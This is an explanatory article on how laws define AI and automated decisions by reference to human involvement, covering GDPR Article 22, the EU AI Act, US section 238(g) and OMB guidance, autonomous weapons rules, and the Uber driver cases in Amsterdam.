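# Legal definitions of AI that depend on the absence of human oversight

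## Why some AI laws ask whether a human is involved

Some laws on artificial intelligence (AI) and automated decisions apply only when no human takes part in a decision, or when the human involved has no real influence on it. The best-known example is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law of 2016. It restricts decisions with serious consequences for a person when they are "based solely on automated processing". Legislators on several continents have adopted similar wording, and some American states and cities have written their own versions.

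Suppose two companies buy the same software to sift job applications. It scans each CV for certain terms, scores a recorded interview, and marks the candidate for rejection or for the next round. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), a survey of how law shapes the human role in automated decisions, uses a similar hiring system as an example. At the first company, an employee opens the list of results every morning and clicks "approve" on each, while the second sends rejections automatically. The software has the same faults at both companies and quite possibly gives applicants the same results. Yet a law that covers only decisions made without a human, read literally, would impose duties towards applicants only on the second company. A stricter law would consider what the employee actually does each morning, and might treat the two companies alike.

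### Definition, coverage test, duty or right

A law can refer to human involvement in its definition of the technology, in its test for which decisions it covers, or in the duties and rights it creates.

Definitions of AI often mention autonomy, the degree to which a system acts without human intervention. The EU's AI Act of 2024 does, as did the British government's 2023 white paper on AI regulation, which described systems that can "make decisions without the express intent or ongoing control of a human". *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites both definitions in a critique of official language about human oversight.

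Under a coverage test, whether a law applies depends on the particular decision rather than the system. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) lists four conditions in Article 22 of the GDPR: (1) there is a decision, (2) it is based on automated data processing, (3) it is based solely on that processing, and (4) it has legal or similarly significant effects on the person. Only the third condition concerns human involvement. The United Kingdom has since defined "solely" in its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) reports that, under the Act, a decision is solely automated where there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision".

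Other provisions require human involvement in systems the law already covers. Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, including by overriding an output or stopping the system. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to trained staff with enough authority. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) points out that Article 14 requires that a human be able to override, but does not require one to be present. Some laws also give people affected by a decision the right to request human involvement. From January 2027, a consumer in Colorado who has suffered an adverse decision can ask for meaningful human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". *The Law of Stop* (2026) considers this the right design for contested loans and grades, since the person wants the decision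 revisited rather than the model halted.

A law's scope trigger is the fact that decides whether it applies at all. Human involvement is a scope trigger when it is part of the law's definition or coverage test, but not when it is part of a duty or a right, because by then the law already applies. The difference matters a lot to a company. If the absence of a human triggers the law, adding a person takes the company out of its scope, whereas if the law requires human review, adding a person is how the company complies.

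Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which binds federal institutions, contrasts with the GDPR in covering systems that assist human decision-makers as well as systems that replace them. It therefore applies whether or not an official is involved. For systems at the two highest impact levels, it requires human involvement at specific points and a human to make the final decision, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes.

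The distinction between a scope trigger and a duty is not always clear. Many scholars read Article 22 of the GDPR as a prohibition with exceptions, and a company that qualifies for none of them has to involve a person in the decision, which closely resembles a duty. Human involvement is still a scope trigger, because once a person is involved enough to count, Article 22 and its safeguards no longer apply, though the rest of the GDPR does. A company that relies on an exception may have to provide a remedy after the decision by letting the affected person ask for a human to reconsider it.

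### What counts as a human in the loop

A human in the loop is a person who must act before an automated output takes effect. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) call this person a gate. They use "switch" for someone who can stop or change an output that would otherwise go ahead, such as a supervisor who has a short time to veto it. An employee who clicks "approve" on every rejection is therefore fully in the loop. Baum and Laux agree, but say that clicking does not make the employee an overseer.

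Crootof and colleagues use "human in the loop" more broadly, for anyone involved in a particular decision made with an algorithm, including someone who merely could have intervened. Their definition doesn't require the person to be effective, because the laws they studied often put people into a process without ensuring that they could do anything useful. They also warn that whether a human is in the loop depends on what the loop includes. In a lift without an operator, the passenger is in the loop if it includes choosing the floor, but nobody is if it covers only the movement between floors. A company describing its own hiring process can likewise choose what the loop includes, and so whether a human is in it.

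Nominal review, or rubber-stamping, is human sign-off that has little or no effect on outcomes. In *Liable, but Not in Control?*, Wagner calls including people in this way "quasi-automation". Meaningful human involvement is review by someone with the knowledge, information, time and authority to reach a different result. No single statute includes all four elements, and each law words its test differently. Colorado's 2022 law on facial recognition by government agencies, which Crootof and colleagues discuss, defines meaningful review by the reviewer's training and authority to alter the decision. Under that definition alone, review by an official with the required training and authority would seem to qualify even if the official had only four seconds per case.

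Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated output even when other evidence contradicts it, or to stop checking for problems because an automated system is monitoring for them. Researchers have found it in experts as well as laypeople, so the presence of a human reviewer is only weak evidence that the reviewer influences the decision.

### The reasons for the trigger

The oldest reason is to protect human dignity. France limited automated decisions in its 1978 data protection law, and the EU adopted a similar rule in Article 15 of its 1995 Data Protection Directive, the predecessor of Article 22 of the GDPR. *Minding the machine* (Bygrave, 2000) describes the European Commission's reasons for first proposing the EU rule in 1990. The Commission wanted to protect people's interest in taking part in decisions that matter to them, and it feared that powerful institutions would judge a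 person solely on a "data shadow", the image of someone that stored records produce. *The right to a human in the loop* (Jones, 2017) also examines dignity as a foundation of this body of law.

If being judged by a machine alone violates a person's dignity, it makes sense for a law to apply when no human is involved, and the machine's accuracy hardly matters. Some scholars reject that premise, including Tal Zarsky, whom Crootof and colleagues quote as calling this view of dignity "neo-Luddite". Even those who accept it have left much unsettled. Huq (2020) observed in *A Right to a Human Decision* that no jurisdiction had precisely defined such a right.

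Lawmakers have also expected humans to catch errors and to fit a general rule to an individual case. Crootof and colleagues give the example of software that estimates a treatment's risk on the assumption that blood transfusions are available. A doctor who knows that the patient is a Jehovah's Witness can correct for that. They also describe how Michigan's unemployment agency let a system called MIDAS accuse people of fraud and begin taking money from their wages and tax refunds without any human involvement. A later audit found that 93 percent of those accusations were wrong, compared with 44 percent where a human had reviewed the case. After a class action, the state agreed to involve a person in every fraud determination. The comparison may somewhat overstate the benefit of human review, since cases weren't randomly assigned to the two groups, and 44 percent is still a terrible error rate.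 But the difference helps explain why a legislature would want a human involved in such decisions.

Recent American policy reflects the same confidence. *Regulating AI* (2026), which compares US state committees' recommendations with research on human-computer interaction, found that committees treated human oversight as an essential safeguard. Georgia's committee recommended human-in-the-loop arrangements "particularly in sensitive sectors", and New Jersey's directed agencies to keep humans actively involved when they deploy generative AI.

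In the explanatory memorandum to the European Commission's *Amended proposal for a Council Directive on the protection of individuals* (1992), the drafters warned that a computer's result looks so objective that "a human decision-maker may attach too much weight" to it and abdicate responsibility. This is automation bias, and it occurs when a human is involved. The same memorandum contains the remark that "human judgment must have its place", which Zuiderveen Borgesius quotes in *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2014). The drafters knew that a reviewer might defer to the computer, but they still limited the rule to decisions that are "solely" automated. On a literal reading, a decision then falls outside the rule even if its reviewer merely defers. Bygrave tried to reconcile this wording with the drafters' concern by treating a decision as solely automated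 whenever no person actively exercises real influence on the outcome, even if someone's name is on it.

The remaining reason is practical. Organisations use software in almost every decision they make, so a law that covered all of it would cover a loan officer using a spreadsheet. Requiring the absence of a human excludes ordinary tools. The clearest American case is the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which makes the human's role part of the definition of the technology. Software that gives recommendations to a health professional is, within limits, not a "medical device" if the professional can independently review the basis for them. The developer then avoids the Food and Drug Administration's slow and expensive approval process, and the professional in effect does the checking that the regulator would otherwise do.

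Crootof and colleagues note that the Act depends on what the developer intends, so nobody has to show that a doctor actually reviews the basis for the software's recommendation. They add that developers have noticed the distinction. The Duke University team behind Sepsis Watch, an alert system for a life-threatening reaction to infection, worked with officials to make sure the system qualified as decision support.

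This approach leaves out systems that work alongside a person, and there are probably many of them. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) observes that much automated decision-making supplements human judgement in practice and so appears to escape the restriction in Article 22.

### Green's survey of 41 policies

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) was the first survey of these rules. Green searched for recent legislation on AI and privacy, read academic work and news coverage, and looked for documents from the vendors and managers of two controversial kinds of American risk assessment: those that predict reoffending or similar outcomes for criminal courts, and a tool that Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses to screen reports of child neglect and abuse. He kept the 41 documents that discussed how humans should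 use or oversee an algorithm. These were 23 proposed or enacted laws, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten manuals, policies and court rulings on the risk assessments. He sorted them by the principle each one emphasised.

| Approach to the human role | Documents | What they are |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict "solely" automated decisions | 20 | All proposed or enacted laws |
| Stress human discretion | 14 | 1 law, 3 pieces of guidance, 10 documents on risk assessments |
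| Ask for "meaningful" human input | 7 | 2 proposed or enacted laws, 5 pieces of guidance |

The 20 documents in the top row are the ones that use human involvement as a scope trigger. They are less independent of one another than the number suggests. Eleven are the GDPR itself, the EU's parallel directive on law enforcement, and the national laws of eight member states and the United Kingdom. The other nine come from Argentina, Bahrain, Brazil, Kenya, Mauritius, Québec, South Africa, Uganda and a bill in the US Senate, and Green describes them as GDPR-style. They also differ in force. Kenya's law, for one, prohibits solely automated decisions by default, while Brazil's permits them and gives the affected person protections. Twelve of the laws in this group include a right to have a human intervene afterwards. (Green gives that figure as twelve of 19, although his appendix lists 20.)

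The 14 documents on discretion mostly reassure readers that a judge or social worker may depart from a score. Ten were included because Green searched specifically for material on those scoring tools, so the row is weak evidence of how common the approach is elsewhere. Canada's directive is the only law among the 14.

Some of the seven documents on meaningful input, such as a Washington State law on facial recognition and the European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act, impose duties. Two others, from the EU's data protection authorities and the UK's Information Commissioner, interpret when Article 22 applies by explaining how much human input takes a decision outside it. Together, the seven suggest that a reviewer must be able to disagree with the algorithm, must understand how it works, and must weigh the other relevant information. Green found that none of them defined "meaningful"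 precisely, and argued that rules limited to "solely" automated decisions invite superficial review.

Green searched for policies purposefully rather than sampling them, so the counts show which approaches existed but not how widespread each was. The survey also concerns government algorithms, although many of the documents cover private companies too. Crootof and colleagues mistakenly describe the forty-odd policies as American, but most of the legislation on the list is from outside the United States.

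The list is also out of date, since it predates the final AI Act, the UK's 2025 Act and Colorado's new right to review. Khan (2026) reports in *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age?* that human-in-the-loop bills have multiplied in the United States since 2025, sector by sector. Khan sorts them into bills that require simple human review, let workers override the machine, make the reviewer gather independent evidence, or reserve certain tasks for people. Nearly all of these bills impose duties or outright bans. But Khan also found bills under which any human review, of a healthcare document for example, exempts a business from disclosing that it used AI.

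## Definitions of the system itself: the US defence act, the EU AI Act and autonomous weapons

The best-known American definition of AI to mention human oversight is in section 238(g) of the U.S. Congress' *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2019* (2018), part of the annual series of laws that set US defence policy. Section 238 ordered the Pentagon to coordinate its AI work under a senior official, and subsection (g) defines AI for that purpose. It lists five things that count as AI, the first of which includes systems that perform tasks "without significant human oversight". This phrase excludes almost nothing, although it appears to mean that a system stops being AI once someone is assigned to watch it.

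### Where the phrase came from

The phrase appears in the *FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act of 2017* (H.R. 4625), which Representative John Delaney and six colleagues introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in December 2017. *US HB4625*, a page on the legislation tracker LegiScan, lists the Senate's S. 2217 as the same bill. Both bills would have set up a committee with 19 voting members to advise the Secretary of Commerce on matters such as jobs, education and bias, but would not have regulated anyone. The definition was loose, in keeping with how little depended on it. It included the remark that "the more human-like the system" is at its tasks, the more it can be said to use AI, and the committee was free to revise the wording.

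Much of the rest of the definition follows a textbook scheme. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019) sorts older academic definitions into systems that think like humans, act like humans, think rationally or act rationally. Three of the five parts of the bill's definition use those headings almost unchanged. None of the academic definitions the report quotes mentions oversight.

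The wording had reached its final form by May 2018 in S. 2806, the U.S. Senate's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence Act of 2018*. The bill removed the comma before "without significant human oversight" and added "when exposed to data sets" to the words about learning. Its sponsors, Joni Ernst and Catherine Cortez Masto, wanted an independent commission to review AI for national security. Congress then created the commission in the same defence act that contains section 238.

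The definition of AI in section 238(g) was a stopgap. The Congressional Research Service explained in January 2019 that it applied only to section 238, which directed the Secretary of Defense to produce a definition by August 2019. The US government had no official definition at the time. The section 238(g) definition has since become one of the two most used in federal law.

### The first definition, word by word

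The first of the five definitions begins with "any artificial system that performs tasks under varying and unpredictable circumstances". "Any artificial system" sets no minimum level of complexity. "Performs tasks" doesn't require a decision about a person, or any decision at all, so the words fit a mine-hunting submarine as well as a hiring tool. "Varying and unpredictable circumstances" excludes machines that repeat one motion in a controlled setting. The drafters may have had in mind the usual contrast with merely automated systems. Those systems typically work in "structured and unchanging environments", according to a definition that the Congressional Research Service quotes.

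"Without significant human oversight" is harder to apply. Oversight is a looser idea than involvement, because a supervisor in another room can oversee a system without taking part in its work. In Aspen Digital's *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act*, an entry in a 2026 collection on definitions of AI, Mark Dalton of the think tank R Street complains that the definition has no threshold for "significant" and adds that courts have barely interpreted it. The clause also produces an odd result for a definition of a technology. Because "performs" describes what a system is doing, the same drone would meet the clause on a patrol that nobody watches and fail it when an operator follows every move.

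The definition continues, "or that can learn from experience and improve performance when exposed to data sets". The second "that" attaches these words directly to "system", so the oversight phrase applies only to the first half. A system that can learn from data therefore counts as AI regardless of human oversight. Dalton quotes the definition correctly, but when he sorts its five parts into groups, he describes the first as covering "autonomous learning systems that operate without human oversight". This treats the two alternatives as a single requirement and makes the definition sound much narrower than it is.

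Someone might object that many models stop learning once they are in use. Developers train an image classifier, freeze it and ship it, and a frozen model arguably can't learn from anything. But it did improve when its developers exposed it to data, and in any case the other four definitions would probably catch it. They cover:

- systems that solve tasks requiring human-like perception, planning or physical action;
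- systems designed to think or act like a human, with neural networks as an example;
- techniques, including machine learning, that approximate a cognitive task;
- systems designed to act rationally.

None of these mentions oversight. The list also begins with "includes", which in a statute normally means that other things may qualify.

The oversight phrase therefore excludes a system only if the system learns nothing, has a person watching it, and fails four other broad definitions. A remotely steered robot with little or no software of its own might be excluded this way, but few people would call it AI anyway. The phrase can also include systems that learn nothing. For example, a hand-coded autopilot that flies unattended through bad weather satisfies the first half of the first definition.

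### How other federal rules use it

Congress reused section 238(g)'s definition in the AI in Government Act of 2020 and the Advancing American AI Act of 2022, which requires agencies to keep inventories of their AI. President Trump's Executive Order 13960 of 2020 also used it as a reference point. Dalton is right that section 238(g) alone doesn't bind agencies outside defence, but these later instruments extend its wording to most of the federal government.

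The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises agencies, has settled for them whether the definition covers systems under human oversight. Its current memorandum on agencies' use of AI, M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), adopts section 238(g) and adds four points of "technical context". According to the fourth, the definition covers systems that are fully, partly or not at all autonomous, and systems that operate "both with and without human oversight". The memorandum it replaced, M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management* (2024), had the same sentence, although the two administrations disagreed about much else in AI policy.

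The other points of context matter more in practice. One includes both supervised and unsupervised machine learning. "Supervised" here means that developers train a model on examples people have labelled, not that anyone oversees the finished system. Another provides that no system is too simple to qualify, even if its model has few parameters. A third excludes systems "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules". HIMSS's *OMB Memo on Federal Agency use of AI* (2024), a fact sheet from a health technology association, lists the same exclusion in its summary of the 2024 memorandum.

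That exclusion removes the hand-coded autopilot, the kind of system that the oversight phrase could have added. Under OMB's reading, the phrase therefore adds or removes hardly any systems. The exclusion may not fit the statute, because an unattended system running on fixed rules meets the literal words of the first definition. Nobody seems to have tested this in court.

The inventories confirm that a system can meet the definition even when it is under significant human oversight. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) tells agencies to apply section 238(g) as M-25-21 interprets it, then lists 20 common uses that they may report together. These include writing first drafts, summarising long reports, generating code and sorting incoming email. In most of these uses, a member of staff reads the result and decides what to do with it.

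The human's role matters at a later stage. M-25-21 reserves its strictest requirements, such as testing before deployment and an impact assessment, for "high-impact" AI, whose output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with significant effects. An agency can accept that its software is AI and still avoid those requirements by arguing that its staff base their decisions mainly on something else. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports roughly this reasoning from the Office of Personnel Management, the federal human resources agency, which holds that AI that supports the evaluation of applicants likely falls outside the stricter category. Yet OMB's list of presumptively high-impact uses includes pre-employment screening where the AI is a principal basis, and M-25-21 recognises that risks can arise when AI "merely informs" a decision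 and whether or not a human oversees it. Any dispute over a given tool will then be about how much the reviewer relies on the score, which is difficult to establish from outside.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Pat Harrigan offered in June, would rewrite much of section 238 to prepare the Pentagon for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds human experts across many fields. It would keep the definition's wording but move it from subsection (g) to subsection (h). Other laws cite the definition as "238(g)", and the amendment's only conforming change is to the section's heading, so those citations would point to the wrong subsection.

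### The 2020 definition

Congress wrote a second definition, without the oversight phrase, in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, now at 15 U.S.C. 9401 (U.S. Code, 2020). It defines AI as a machine-based system that works towards objectives set by people and can produce predictions, recommendations or decisions that affect a real or virtual environment. The definition adds that such systems use machine and human inputs to perceive an environment, turn those perceptions into models through automated analysis, and use the models to formulate options for information or action.

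People appear in this definition only as the source of objectives and inputs. It covers recommendations as well as decisions, so software that only advises an official counts as AI even if the official always rejects its advice. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and President Trump's order of January 2025 both use this version. The federal government therefore has two definitions in force, and an agency may have to apply one to its inventory and the other to an executive order, though the choice makes little difference where human oversight is concerned.

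The wording comes from the definition of an AI system adopted in 2019 by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies. Congress copied the definition's first sentence nearly word for word but left out the second, which described AI systems as designed to operate with "varying levels of autonomy". European legislators used that phrase.

### Autonomy as a matter of degree

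The OECD revised its definition in November 2023. The revised sentence on autonomy states that AI systems vary in their levels of autonomy and in how far they adapt after deployment, so it doesn't exclude any system. In its 2024 explanatory memorandum, the OECD described autonomy as the degree to which a system can learn or act without human involvement once people have delegated a process to it. The OECD also accepted that people may supervise the system at any stage of its life.

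The EU's AI Act made autonomy part of its definition of an AI system. The European Commission's first draft of 2021 mentioned autonomy in an explanatory paragraph but not in the definition, which relied on a list of programming techniques. The member states proposed adding "elements of autonomy" in 2022, and the final Article 3(1) covers a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". The system must also infer, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. It "may" adapt after deployment, so a system that doesn't adapt can still qualify.

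Recital 12, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, sets a minimum level of autonomy, although "varying levels" could literally include zero. Under the recital, AI systems have "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement" and some capability to operate without human intervention. The Commission's guidelines of February 2025 treat this as a necessary condition but make it very easy to meet, excluding only systems designed to work solely with full manual human involvement. A system has enough independence even if a person has to type in every input, as long as it then produces an output that nobody controlled by hand or specified exactly. On that approach, a program that suggests a diagnosis counts as autonomous, even though it runs only when a doctor opens it and its suggestion has no effect unless the doctor agrees. The guidelines aren't binding, and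 the EU's Court of Justice could read the article differently, but the article lists "recommendations" among an AI system's outputs, which would make it hard for the Court to require much more independence.

In the AI Act, autonomy describes how the software produces its output, so a company can't take its product out of the Article 3(1) definition by hiring someone to review that output. The Act deals with human review separately, in its later provisions on exemptions from the high-risk category and the duty of oversight.

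### Three systems under each wording

The differences are easier to see with three examples: (1) a spreadsheet with a formula someone wrote to add up applicants' test scores, (2) an image classifier that developers trained on labelled photographs of machine parts, where an inspector checks every result, and (3) an AI agent, which is a program built on a language model, that books travel and answers email for hours while nobody watches.

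| Wording | Spreadsheet | Classifier with an inspector | Unwatched agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 238(g), read alone | Probably not AI | AI, because it learns from data | AI |
| Section 238(g), as OMB reads it | Not AI: a person wrote all its rules | AI | AI |
| 15 U.S.C. 9401 | Probably not AI: it builds no model | AI | AI |
| EU AI Act, Article 3(1) | Not AI: it infers nothing | AI | AI |

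The answer for the spreadsheet under section 238(g) is "probably" because the reference to techniques that approximate a cognitive task is so vague. Dalton thinks it could arguably cover basic statistical models and rule-based systems. The Commission's guidelines are clearer, and list standard spreadsheet software without AI features as excluded from the EU definition.

The inspector is relevant to only one entry in the table, the one for section 238(g)'s first definition. The inspector's checks could exclude the classifier under the first half of that definition, but the second half includes it anyway, so every answer in the table would be the same without the inspector. The agent differs from the classifier in exactly what the oversight phrase describes, yet the law classifies them alike.

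The wordings give different results if the spreadsheet changes slightly. Suppose its owner has it fit a straight line to past applicants' scores and later job ratings, then uses the line to predict how new applicants will perform. The program has now learned two numbers from data. A federal agency should probably treat it as AI, since OMB makes no exception for models with few parameters. The Commission's guidelines exclude simple prediction systems and well-established methods such as linear regression, on the ground that they do no more than basic data processing, though lawyers could argue about where that exception ends. This disagreement is about how much inference makes a program AI, and it does not depend on whether anyone checks the predictions.

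### Weapons that select and engage targets

The human's role is central to the definition of autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator". The directive classifies weapons by which functions they can carry out without a person, regardless of how sophisticated their software is, so a weapon can be autonomous without containing any AI.

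The word "further" means that a weapon can count as autonomous even though somebody has to switch it on, as long as it doesn't need a person after that. The word "can" makes the definition depend on what the weapon is able to do, so an operator who watches and may call off an attack doesn't change its classification. The Phalanx gun on American warships is an autonomous weapon under this definition because it can detect and shoot down incoming missiles by itself, even though a sailor stands ready to stop it. The first clause of section 238(g), by contrast, depends on whether the system is in fact left to operate on its own.

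The directive expressly includes "operator-supervised" autonomous weapons, which let an operator override them but need no further input to attack. The 2012 version did the same for "human-supervised" weapons, which the Congressional Research Service defined separately in 2019 as weapons designed so that operators can end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". In Baum and Laux's terms, the operator of such a weapon is a switch. A semi-autonomous weapon has a gate, because it is intended to engage only targets that an operator has already selected, although it may itself find, track and rank potential targets for the operator.

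Three Senate bills from 2026 would put definitions like these into statute. All three take their definition of AI from 15 U.S.C. 9401 and include operator-supervised weapons.

The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (S. 4656), which Kirsten Gillibrand introduced in June, stays closest to the directive. It would require written approval from at least an under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before the Pentagon deploys AI for "high-consequence" uses. These uses include autonomous and operator-supervised weapons. They also include AI that recommends targets for lethal operations, so leaving the final choice to a person would not by itself avoid the requirement.

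The *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), Adam Schiff's bill of the same month (S. 4697), has a broader definition. It covers weapons that, after activation, can "identify, select, or engage targets" without contact with a person or further input from one. Because of the "or", a drone that only identifies targets by itself would count as autonomous, even if it fires solely at those an operator picks. The same drone would also count as semi-autonomous, because the bill's definition of that term includes weapons that identify potential targets on their own. The overlap probably does little harm, because the bill's design and safety requirements apply to both types of weapon when they use AI to recommend, prioritise or engage targets.

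The third bill is the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), from Chris Coons and Jack Reed. It defines an autonomous weapon almost as the directive does. It also defines "autonomy" as a capability that lets an action be automatic or, within set boundaries, self-governing "with minimal human oversight". As in section 238(g), an "or" weakens the oversight phrase, because an automatic action qualifies regardless of how much human oversight there is.

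| Instrument | What the weapon can do without further intervention | Are operator-supervised weapons included? | Does supervision reduce the requirements? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Select and engage targets | Yes | Yes, for some defensive uses |
| S. 4656 | Select and engage targets | Yes | Not for designation as high-consequence |
| S. 4697 | Identify, select or engage targets | Yes | Not for the basic design requirements, which also cover semi-autonomous weapons that use AI |
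| Coons–Reed bill | Select and engage targets | Yes | Yes, for some defensive uses |

The directive and the Coons–Reed bill account for supervision through exemptions. The directive normally requires senior officials to review an autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding. It waives this requirement for some operator-supervised weapons, including those that target objects such as missiles, not people, to defend crewed bases and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. The waiver makes practical sense because nobody can approve each shot against a salvo of missiles, and the military has used such defences for decades.

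The Coons–Reed bill has a similar exemption for operator-supervised weapons but does not limit it to crewed bases and vehicles. The exemption would release these weapons from the bill's review process and from its duty to ensure that personnel "consistently monitor" deployed weapons that use AI. The bill describes an operator-supervised weapon as one designed to let an operator override it, so a weapon with a working override could qualify, and the monitoring duty would then no longer require anyone to be at the controls. A separate ban on using lethal force without "appropriate levels of human judgment" would still apply. The bill also exempts weapons that no one continuously monitors, but only after the Pentagon completes a review, finds the weapon safer and more reliable than continuously supervised alternatives, and gives Congress's defence committees 30 days to object.

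## The EU data protection rule on solely automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, is worded as a right "not to be subject to" solely automated decisions with serious effects. It expressly includes profiling, the use of software to evaluate someone, for example by predicting their health, reliability or performance at work.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can break it even if nobody complains. The article's phrase "right not to be subject" could also have meant that people have to object. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), this was the Court's first opportunity to interpret the article, more than five years after it took effect.

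### The elements of Article 22

The CJEU counts three conditions: a decision, solely automated processing, and a legal or similarly significant effect. (The list of four in the first section splits the middle one in two.)

The GDPR doesn't define "decision", and the Court reads the word broadly. Recital 71 gives two examples: software that turns down someone's online application for credit, and online recruitment in which no person takes part. Under the recital, a decision "may include a measure", so an organisation can make a decision without issuing anything that looks like a formal ruling.

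A decision has a legal effect if it changes someone's rights or contractual status. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) gives the examples of cancelling a contract and refusing a social benefit. A "similarly significant" effect is vaguer. The EU's data protection authorities consider whether the decision substantially affects someone's circumstances or choices, how long the effect lasts, and whether it leads to exclusion or discrimination. Refusing someone a job or a loan usually qualifies, while showing a targeted advertisement usually doesn't.

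An organisation may take a solely automated decision in three situations:

- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person;
- EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's interests;
- the person has given explicit consent.

Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Article 22(3) doesn't apply these safeguards to decisions authorised by law, but the CJEU held that the authorising law must guarantee them too. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data such as health records.

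An organisation covered by Article 22 must also tell people that it is using automated decision-making and give them "meaningful information about the logic involved". This duty matters in practice because most of the litigation began with someone who had lost a loan or a job and wanted to know why.

### Why the older rule was a dead letter

The French data protection law of January 1978 had two versions of the rule. When a decision involved judging someone's behaviour, a court could not base it even partly on an automated profile of that person. Public authorities and private organisations could rely partly on such a profile, but could not use it as the *sole* basis for a decision. In the original French, the word "seul" ("sole") appears only in the sentence on administrative and private decisions, although Rijo describes the rule for courts as a ban on relying solely on automated processing.

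Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive extended the weaker version across the EU. It covered decisions based solely on automated processing "intended to evaluate certain personal aspects" of someone, such as creditworthiness or conduct. Commentators came to regard it as having little practical effect. In a 2017 chapter on the right not to be subject to automated decisions, Isak Mendoza and Lee Bygrave called it a second-class right that authorities rarely enforced.

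There were several reasons for this. The directive did not make clear whether people had to claim the right it granted, and someone who doesn't know that software rejected them is unlikely to claim it. The exceptions for contracts and for decisions authorised by law were wide. Above all, few organisations at the time let a computer make an important decision without involving any employee, and on a literal reading, one employee's involvement was enough to take the decision outside the rule.

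Little human involvement was needed to keep a credit score outside the rule, as a 2014 judgment of Germany's Federal Court of Justice shows. A woman whose car loan had initially fallen through wanted SCHUFA to explain how it calculated her credit score. The court held that a score is not an automated decision if it merely provides the basis for a final decision that a person still has to take. SCHUFA could keep its formula secret, even though the lender, whose employee took the final decision, did not know the formula.

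### More than a "token gesture"

Article 22 kept the word "solely", so it could have failed in the same way. The EU's data protection authorities, acting as the Article 29 Working Party, tried to prevent this in guidelines adopted in October 2017 and revised in February 2018. The Working Party's successor, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), endorsed the guidelines on the day the GDPR took effect.

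The Working Party wrote that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating" human involvement. If an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles without actually influencing the result, the decision is still solely automated. Oversight has to be meaningful, not "just a token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The organisation's data protection impact assessment, which the GDPR requires for risky processing, should also record how much human involvement there is and at what stage.

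This is close to Bygrave's proposed reading of the 1995 rule. It means that Article 22 still applies to the company in the first section, even though an employee clicks "approve" on every rejection.

The guidelines combine two kinds of test that can give different answers: whether the reviewer has authority, competence and access to the data, and whether the reviewer has "actual influence on the result". Suppose a loan officer has full authority, reads every file and agrees with the software in 995 cases out of 1,000. The software may be very good, or the officer may have stopped thinking about the cases. The guidelines set no minimum override rate or time per case, so a regulator would have to investigate which explanation is right. An override rate of zero over thousands of cases would be strong evidence of nominal review, but a rate of half a percent proves little either way.

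The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), gave more detail in guidance on meaningful human intervention that it published for consultation in March 2025. The guidance groups questions for organisations under people, technology and design, process, and governance. They include whether reviewers have enough time, whether the screen shows them the information they need, and whether they can depart from the output without trouble from their managers. The same questions arise under the AI Act's separate duty of human oversight. The AP didn't say how many bad answers would make human review a token gesture, and neither its guidance nor the Working Party's binds a court.

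### Uber's drivers in the Amsterdam courts

Four drivers in Britain and Portugal brought the best-known court case on human review under Article 22. They sued Uber in Amsterdam, where it has its European headquarters, after it deactivated their accounts for alleged fraud.

Uber told the district court that its software only flagged suspicious activity. It said that a specialist team in Kraków then investigated by hand, and that two employees had to agree before Uber deactivated an account permanently. In March 2021 the court accepted this description and found that the decisions were not solely automated. Uber's software had also imposed temporary blocks without human involvement, but the court thought these were too short-lived to affect the drivers significantly.

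The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed the main finding in April 2023. Uber had described its procedure in general terms but not what its employees had actually done in these drivers' cases, so the court concluded that Uber had not shown that the human involvement was much more than a purely symbolic act. The drivers were therefore entitled to information about the logic behind the decisions. In related rulings on the same day, the court also applied Article 22 to some of the automated processes that Uber and its competitor Ola used to manage drivers, including fraud probability scores.

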